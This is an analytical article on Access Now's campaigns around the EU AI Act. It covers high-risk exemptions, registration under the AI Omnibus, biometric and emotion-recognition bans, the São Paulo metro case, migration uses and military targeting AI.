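The draft put nearly all the duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems. Access Now wanted more duties for "users", the organisations that deploy the systems, because a provider cannot foresee every setting. It also wanted the planned public database to cover uses as well as products. A student, for example, needs to know whether their university uses a piece of admissions software, not just that it is on sale in the EU. The coalition of 115 organisations made similar demands that November. Access Now listed individual rights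 and a way to update every risk category among its main goals.

The outcomes below follow the text of the Act that ETO Agora reproduces, before the 2026 amendments.

| Demand in 2021 | Result in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Every user of a high-risk system assesses its impact on rights | Weakened. The duty covers public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of credit-scoring and some insurance systems |
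| A public database shows where high-risk systems are in use | Weakened. Public bodies register their uses, but most private users don't, and police and migration entries stay hidden from the public |
| Users publish their impact assessments | Weakened. Public bodies that must register publish a summary |
| People can complain to an authority | Adopted |
| People can demand reasons for a decision | Weakened. They can ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them |
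| Regulators can add new bans | Refused. The Commission reviews the list every year, but a new ban needs new legislation |
| The Commission can add whole new areas to the high-risk list | Refused. It can add uses only within the eight existing areas |
| Private standards bodies have less influence | Refused. Companies that follow an official technical standard still benefit from a presumption that they comply |

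Access Now got more of what it wanted on accountability to individuals than on the structure of the law. The final Act includes a complaints procedure and a right to an explanation, neither of which was in the 2021 draft. It is hard to say how much credit the campaigners deserve, because the EU's data protection authorities had also criticised the draft for ignoring the people affected.

### How a listed system escapes the main duties

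Of all the changes to the draft, Article 6(3) worried Access Now most. The Commission had proposed that every use on the high-risk list should carry duties, but during negotiations legislators added this article, which lets a provider decide that its own system is an exception. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* blames lobbying by industry and governments, and notes that the European Parliament's own Legal Service had given a negative opinion.

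The list includes AI that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for benefits. Suppose a company sells welfare offices software that translates applicants' letters, sorts their documents and summarizes each case. A caseworker reads the summary and decides.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four grounds for an exemption:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
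- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement.
- It performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

The company chooses the last ground. It has a good case for translation, since the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists translating initial documents, indexing and searching as examples of preparatory work. The case for the summary is more doubtful, because if the summary omits a doctor's letter, the caseworker may reject a valid claim. But the company makes the initial decision about whether the exemption applies, and it is barred from claiming it only if the system profiles people, for example by automatically evaluating their health or finances.

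Once the company decides that its software is exempt, the Act no longer requires it to manage risks, check the quality of its data or design the product for human oversight. The welfare office no longer has to carry out an impact assessment under the Act, and applicants lose the Act's right to an explanation, because both apply only to high-risk systems. The company must still write down its reasoning and register the system under Article 49(2), as activeMind.legal explains. An authority can ask for the reasoning and overrule the company.

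Some exemption makes sense, because a translation tool needs less supervision than software that scores claimants. But the company with most to gain from being exempt applies the test first, which Hidvégi, Leufer and Massé objected to in 2021. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha and Yeung, 2025) likewise criticises the Act for delegating critical tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress.

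The Commission has since tried to narrow the exemption through its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on which it consulted in May 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft lets a component of a larger system qualify for the exemption only if it is genuinely separable, performs strictly procedural or preparatory functions and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The company would struggle to show that its case summaries meet those conditions. However, guidelines don't bind the courts, and they help only if an authority knows which companies to check.

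### Failure for rights or burden on business?

The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Leufer called it "a failure from a human rights perspective" and "a victory for industry and police", according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Artificial Intelligence Act in EU Slammed as Rights 'Failure'*. Less than three years earlier, he had hoped the Act would set a global standard, as the GDPR had. Others were a little milder. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International called the Act a disappointing milestone. Karolina Iwańska of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law saw "severe shortcomings" but promised to work for the strongest possible implementation.

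Leufer's verdict is fair if the Act is compared with what Access Now had asked for, particularly on policing and migration. But the Act left people's GDPR rights in place and added bans, duties and a complaints procedure, so his verdict is too harsh if the comparison is with the previous law.

Industry and its supporters thought the Act went too far. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which Tafani quotes, described an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger upfront safeguards and lighter rules that encourage investment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus to simplify the Act. The Commission initially estimated that the broader package of simplifications would save €297 million to €433 million, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*.

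The final Omnibus describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" because technical standards and national authorities were late. That is a reason to prepare better or wait, but it doesn't show that the duties themselves are excessive. The main duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun, so nobody could measure what they cost in practice. Access Now had warned in 2021 against relying on standards bodies, because campaigners have little influence there, and those bodies' delays later helped to postpone the law.

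### The fight over registration

The Omnibus proposal would have deleted the duty to register under Article 49(2). The welfare software company would still have had to write down why it considered itself exempt, and authorities could still have asked to see the document, but they would have had no list of companies to ask.

On 10 February 2026 Access Now published *A call to EU legislators*, a joint letter against the deletion with 60 signatories by EDRi's count. The signatories argued that authorities would not notice if companies claimed 3,000 exemptions in one country and six in another. They added that careless providers could undercut responsible ones, and that people affected by a system would not know there was an exemption to challenge. The Commission expected the deletion to save each company only about €100, the cost of two and a half hours' work. The signatories warned that the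 Act could become "optional self-regulation", which had been Access Now's objection to ethics guidelines.

The comparison with €100 is effective because the figure comes from the Commission itself. €100 probably understates what companies stood to gain, since an entry in a public database can attract questions from journalists and regulators, though the database is meant to invite such questions.

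The campaigners mostly won. The deal that Parliament and Council reached on 7 May 2026 restored the duty to register, as IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports, but the final text shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or name the countries where they offer the system, both of which were on the original list in Statewatch's *Annex II*. They must still state which of the four conditions they rely on. The public could therefore learn that the welfare software performs a "preparatory task", but not why the company thinks so, and could not use the entries to compare countries as the letter had described. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

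In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), Access Now and eight other organisations welcomed that the deal restored registration and kept impact assessments, but feared that organisations would reuse their data protection paperwork for the assessments and overlook other rights. They still urged Parliament to reject the whole Omnibus, arguing that reopening a law before its main duties apply teaches companies that they can keep lobbying after they lose a vote. Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

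The duties for listed uses, such as hiring and welfare decisions, now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, begin on 2 August 2028, a year late. AI in machinery will follow separate rules under machinery law, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The delay will have effects beyond those dates, because systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private employers have no such deadline. A company that installs hiring software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could keep using it indefinitely without the Act's high-risk safeguards.

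## Which uses of AI do they want banned, and on what grounds?

Access Now wants governments to ban software that identifies people in public places, reads their emotions, or guesses traits such as gender and political views from their bodies. It also wants bans on crime-prediction AI and various uses of AI in migration control, and a halt to AI in military targeting. Its staff usually argue both that the software doesn't work and that it violates people's rights.

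More accurate technology weakens some of these reasons but not others. Suppose police put cameras in a square that 100,000 people cross each day, and the software wrongly matches one passer-by in 1,000 to a wanted person, causing 100 false alarms a day. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 100,000, there is only one false alarm a day, and the objection about mistakes becomes much weaker. But the cameras still scan all 100,000 people, and a government can now identify who came to a protest in the square more reliably.

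Facial recognition has already become much more accurate in good conditions. In a 2018 test with 26.6 million photographs, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best software failed in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. Street cameras produce worse pictures than the portraits in that test, but if a campaign had relied on facial recognition being inaccurate, its case would have been getting weaker for years.

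### The cameras in the São Paulo metro

In 2018, the Brazilian consumer organisation Idec sued ViaQuatro, which runs a metro line in São Paulo, over its use of emotion recognition. ViaQuatro had put cameras on advertising panels in seven stations. When a passenger looked at a panel for more than half a second, software from AdMobilize recorded an age group, a gender (male or female) and one of seven "emotions", which included "calm" and "neutral".

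Access Now filed an expert opinion on 23 June 2020, according to its *Data for sale in Brazil* (2020). Leufer wrote the opinion with Verónica Arroyo, who worked on Latin American policy. They began with ViaQuatro's defence that it only detected faces and gathered anonymous statistics. Detection tells a company whether a picture contains a face and where. To assign a gender or an emotion, the software must capture and analyse that person's face, even if it deletes the image a moment later. Arroyo and Leufer were less convincing when they wrote that AdMobilize could identify individuals, because they showed that the cameras captured enough data to make this possible but not that anybody had done it.

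Their argument about emotions relied on a 2019 research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who tested the common belief that people's faces reveal what they feel. The reviewers found that people show the same emotion with different expressions, that the same expression can accompany different emotions, and that researchers have paid too little attention to culture and context. Barrett told The Verge that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. A camera that detects anger from scowls would therefore miss most angry passengers and would flag people who scowl because they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes.

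AdMobilize claimed 80% accuracy, but ViaQuatro told the court that the estimates had low precision and offered this as evidence that the system could not identify anyone.

An accuracy figure like 80% means little unless we know what the testers compared the software's answers with. If they used photographs that other people had labelled "happy" or "angry", a perfect score would show that the software names expressions as an observer would, but not that it identifies what the person in the photograph felt. Engineers might do better by adding information about a person's heart rate, voice or situation. If the results then matched what people said they felt, Barrett's review would no longer be a reason for a ban.

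Gender recognition is harder to fix. In 2019, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder tested four commercial services on 2,450 Instagram portraits, comparing the results with the gender people had given themselves in hashtags. On average, the services were right about 98.3% of cisgender women and 97.6% of cisgender men. They misclassified trans men as women up to 38% of the time, and they were wrong about every non-binary person because they offered only two answers. More varied training pictures might reduce the errors for trans men, but a photograph still can't show what gender a person knows themselves to be. In work that Arroyo and Leufer cite, the researcher Os Keyes argues that the software assigns people a gender, whereas for trans people their own knowledge of it comes first.

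### How the courts ruled

Early in the case a judge ordered ViaQuatro to turn off the cameras. The district judge Patrícia Martins Conceição confirmed that order on 7 May 2021 (São Paulo Court of Appeals, 2021). ViaQuatro had to prove that its system stored no personal data, but it had never asked for an expert examination of its equipment in the case. In any event, she held, it had filmed passengers for commercial gain without their knowledge or consent. She did not rule on whether software can read emotions, and she let ViaQuatro restart the system if it first got passengers' informed consent.

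Idec had asked for R$100 million in collective damages and got R$100,000. An appeal court raised this to R$500,000 on 10 May 2023, though ViaQuatro could still appeal (Idec, 2023). Access Now pointed out that the judge had criticised the same lack of transparency as its experts, but her reasoning shows no sign of drawing on their account of the science.

The judge also contrasted the advertising cameras with security cameras, which she called acceptable and even necessary, so her ruling on advertising and consent was of little use against cameras that the authorities justified by public safety. In March 2022 a court ordered the city's main metro company, whose network carries nearly 5 million people a day, to stop using a separate facial recognition system, according to Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (2022). But the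 metro later got permission to run its cameras, according to the law firm BMA. The city also planned a scheme called Smart Sampa, with 20,000 facial recognition cameras. One judge suspended the tender, partly because he feared the scheme would reproduce structural racism, but a higher court let it go ahead, J1 Diário reported.

### The bans Access Now proposed in 2021

In its August 2021 submission on the draft AI Act, Access Now proposed banning all emotion recognition, including for patients. The EU's data protection authorities also wanted a ban but would have allowed some health uses. Access Now replied that patients need protection from a pseudoscientific product. It noted that Paul Ekman, the psychologist whose theory underlies most face-reading software, had called most of what he saw in the field pseudoscience.

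Other arguments in the submission don't depend on whether the science behind emotion recognition is sound. If police detain a man in a crowd because software rates him as aggressive, he loses his freedom whether or not the software was right. Workers who think a camera is scoring their mood will put on a smile, as staff had to at Canon offices in China where some doors opened only for smiling faces.

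Access Now said it would consider exceptions if scientists proved that a system worked and it also respected fundamental rights. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that emotion recognition violates freedom of thought, an absolute right. Software that could read people's feelings would intrude on their thoughts more than software that guesses, so it could hardly respect that right. The exception makes more sense for someone who chooses the technology, such as a patient who can't speak and wants help communicating, because the case for banning that use does depend on whether the product works.

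In the submission, Access Now also called for a ban on inferring traits that bodily data doesn't fully determine, including gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political views. It criticized Michal Kosinski, a psychologist who reported in 2021 that an algorithm shown one liberal's face and one conservative's could tell which was which 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access Now called such claims ridiculous and objected that they treat opinions as biologically fixed: "I can change my political views, but I cannot change my face."

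This is well phrased but a poor refutation, because a correlation doesn't require faces to determine opinions. Software may pick up on glasses, beards or the way people pose. A better reason for the ban is that a government that doesn't care about fairness could use even a weak correlation to decide whom to watch, although an accuracy of 72% is far too low to judge an individual fairly.

Access Now wanted a ban on identifying people in public, whoever does it and by whatever method. The draft banned only live identification by police, with exceptions. Access Now replied that people will be just as afraid to protest if police identify them from a recording the next day, and that Clearview AI searches stored pictures rather than live video. It opposed any exception because the cameras would stay up between uses, and people walking past couldn't know whether the software was on.

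However, its proposed wording was too broad. It covered automated recognition of faces, voices and other features in publicly accessible spaces "for any purposes". Taken literally, this would ban people from unlocking their phones with their faces on a bus.

### From identifying people to diagnosing them

Access Now's report *Bodily harms* (Wang and Ahmed, 2023), to which Leufer contributed, distinguishes "hard" biometrics, which establish who someone is, from "soft" biometrics, which sort people by age, mood or state of health. Wang and Ahmed warn that as governments regulate identification more strictly, companies are turning to less regulated uses of voice analysis, eye tracking and brain sensors, which they claim can detect conditions such as depression, autism or Parkinson's disease.

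Xiaowei Wang and Shazeda Ahmed, both at UCLA's Center on Race and Digital Justice, argue that even accurate systems of this kind would have two problems. They need a baseline of normal behaviour, which disabled people often fall outside, and they tend to spread to new uses. A clinic may buy an eye tracker to measure a patient's nervousness, and police may later use the same technique as a lie detector. Some developers suggest federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Wang and Ahmed reply that some uses are harmful even if they preserve privacy.

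The report is based on documents and interviews, so it can show how a tool might spread but not how often this happens. Its criticism of companies that promise to "cure" disability also leaves open what to do about a test patients want that detects Parkinson's disease early. A rule against sharing the data with police or employers would address the spread while still letting clinics use the test.

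### What the EU banned

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the prohibited practices. The final version, which took effect in February 2025, bans more than the 2021 draft did but far less than Access Now demanded.

| Ban sought in 2021 | Article 5 as adopted |
|---|---|
| Identifying people in public, by anyone | Covers live identification by police, with three exceptions |
| Identifying people from recordings | No ban, though high-risk duties will apply |
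| Emotion recognition | Covers workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring traits from bodily data | Covers race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life and sexual orientation, but not gender |
| Predicting who will commit crimes | Covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Social scoring by anyone | Covers companies too, but only if the resulting treatment is disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
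| Various uses in migration control | No specific ban |

The Act also forbids companies to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. This ban, which covers Clearview's method, was not in the draft. Legislators also fixed a flaw that Access Now had found in the definitions. The draft applied to emotion recognition only if the data could also identify the person, which might have exempted systems that use heart rate or gait. The final definition of biometric data drops that condition.

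In the EU, Article 5 would not forbid the São Paulo panels, because metro passengers are neither at work nor at school and the list of forbidden inferences leaves out gender. The operator would have to inform passengers and, from December 2027, meet the duties for high-risk systems. The GDPR would probably still require consent, which is close to what the Brazilian judge decided. The ban on emotion recognition covers only work and education, a limit that follows from neither of Access Now's arguments. If software can't infer emotions from workers' faces, it can't do so with shoppers. Legislators seem to have been concerned about power instead, since employees and pupils can't easily refuse.

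### The case for letting police use it

Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must permit it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours.

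Governments argue that a total ban would stop police from using a tool that might find an abducted child in minutes. London's police, whom the Act does not cover, offer some evidence that live facial recognition can work on the street. In the year to September 2025 they scanned more than 3 million faces, made 962 arrests after the deployments and counted ten false alerts. Eight of the ten involved Black people, which is too few cases to establish a rate but enough to justify an investigation.

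Figures like these largely rebut the complaint that the software is useless. But they don't address a warning from the EU's data protection authorities, cited by Access Now, that there will almost always be enough suspects to justify continuous scanning. The Act relies on judicial approval to prevent this, and how much protection that gives depends on the country.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is a minor offence in Hungary, far below the Act's threshold for live identification, so identifying marchers live would be illegal. But police can argue that matching recorded images is not live identification. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, whose board Hidvégi chairs, and other groups argued that the matching could be quick enough to count as live.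 Budapest Pride went ahead that June with a record crowd, and police later said they would not punish those who took part.

The episode supports Access Now's objection to separating live from recorded identification. The crowd came despite the threat, but nobody can count the people who stayed away because of it. The Act's limits on searching recordings are among its duties for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet.

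### Weaker protection at the border

Caterina Rodelli, who works on migration at Access Now, and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition object that the Act gives migrants a separate and weaker set of protections. The Act's text supports their objection. It bans employers from using software to read employees' emotions but lets border authorities use lie detectors on asylum seekers, subject to the duties for high-risk systems. Border control areas don't count as publicly accessible spaces, so the ban on live identification doesn't apply there. The EU's large migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply.

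Governments reply that border officers have to establish who people are, often without documents, and that travellers expect checks at the border. This is a fair argument for comparing fingerprints or matching a face to a passport. It doesn't justify lie detectors, because Barrett's findings apply to asylum seekers' faces as much as to anyone else's. Asylum seekers also have even less power to refuse than employees do, and a wrong result could help send someone back to danger. If legislators limited the emotion ban to places where people can't refuse, they had no good reason to leave out the border.

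### AI in war

The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems, so Access Now has had to address armies and technology companies directly. In May 2024 it published *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence*, about the Israeli targeting systems Lavender and The Gospel. The article argues that talk of AI escaping human control has distracted people from the fairly unsophisticated surveillance systems armies already use to choose targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

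Two years later the concern had spread to general-purpose models. Arms Control Today (2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. On 15 June Access Now and Amnesty International published a response they had co-written, the *Joint statement on AI in warfare*. The signatories now number 137 organisations and 165 individuals, dozens of whom work for Google, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They call on states to stop using AI in targeting and to disclose how they use it now. They also want companies to stop selling AI for choosing targets, and to withhold other decision-support tools from military use until meaningful human control is possible.

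The signatories say that the data are unreliable and biased, but that errors are not their only concern. The US and Israel reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours. The signatories argue that at that speed, a person who approves each target may have no time to check it and becomes a rubber stamp. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also warns that armies may come to accept a probability instead of a legal judgement.

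Supporters of military AI say that it makes attacks more precise. The laws of war require commanders to take precautions to spare civilians, and software that detected a school next to a target, or a family entering a building, would help them do so. The joint statement says that in practice military AI has made warfare more destructive, but it also acknowledges that AI's role in Iran remains largely unclear. Commanders who wanted a heavy bombardment might have ordered one without AI.

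Even if AI makes each strike more precise, the total number of mistakes can rise because armies can strike faster. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 targets and 10% are mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army strike 4,000 targets, mistakes double from 100 to 200. Supporters would need to show that fewer civilians die overall, not only that each strike is more accurate. Governments could help settle this by publishing an account of how they use these systems, as the signatories ask.

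International rules are at an early stage. The United States stayed away from UN talks on military AI in June 2026, according to Arms Control Today. In August the UN and the Red Cross jointly called for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). On 21 November governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for these weapons (The Science Diplomat, November 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The text may also miss much of what worries Access Now, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, whereas a system like Maven suggests targets for a person to approve.
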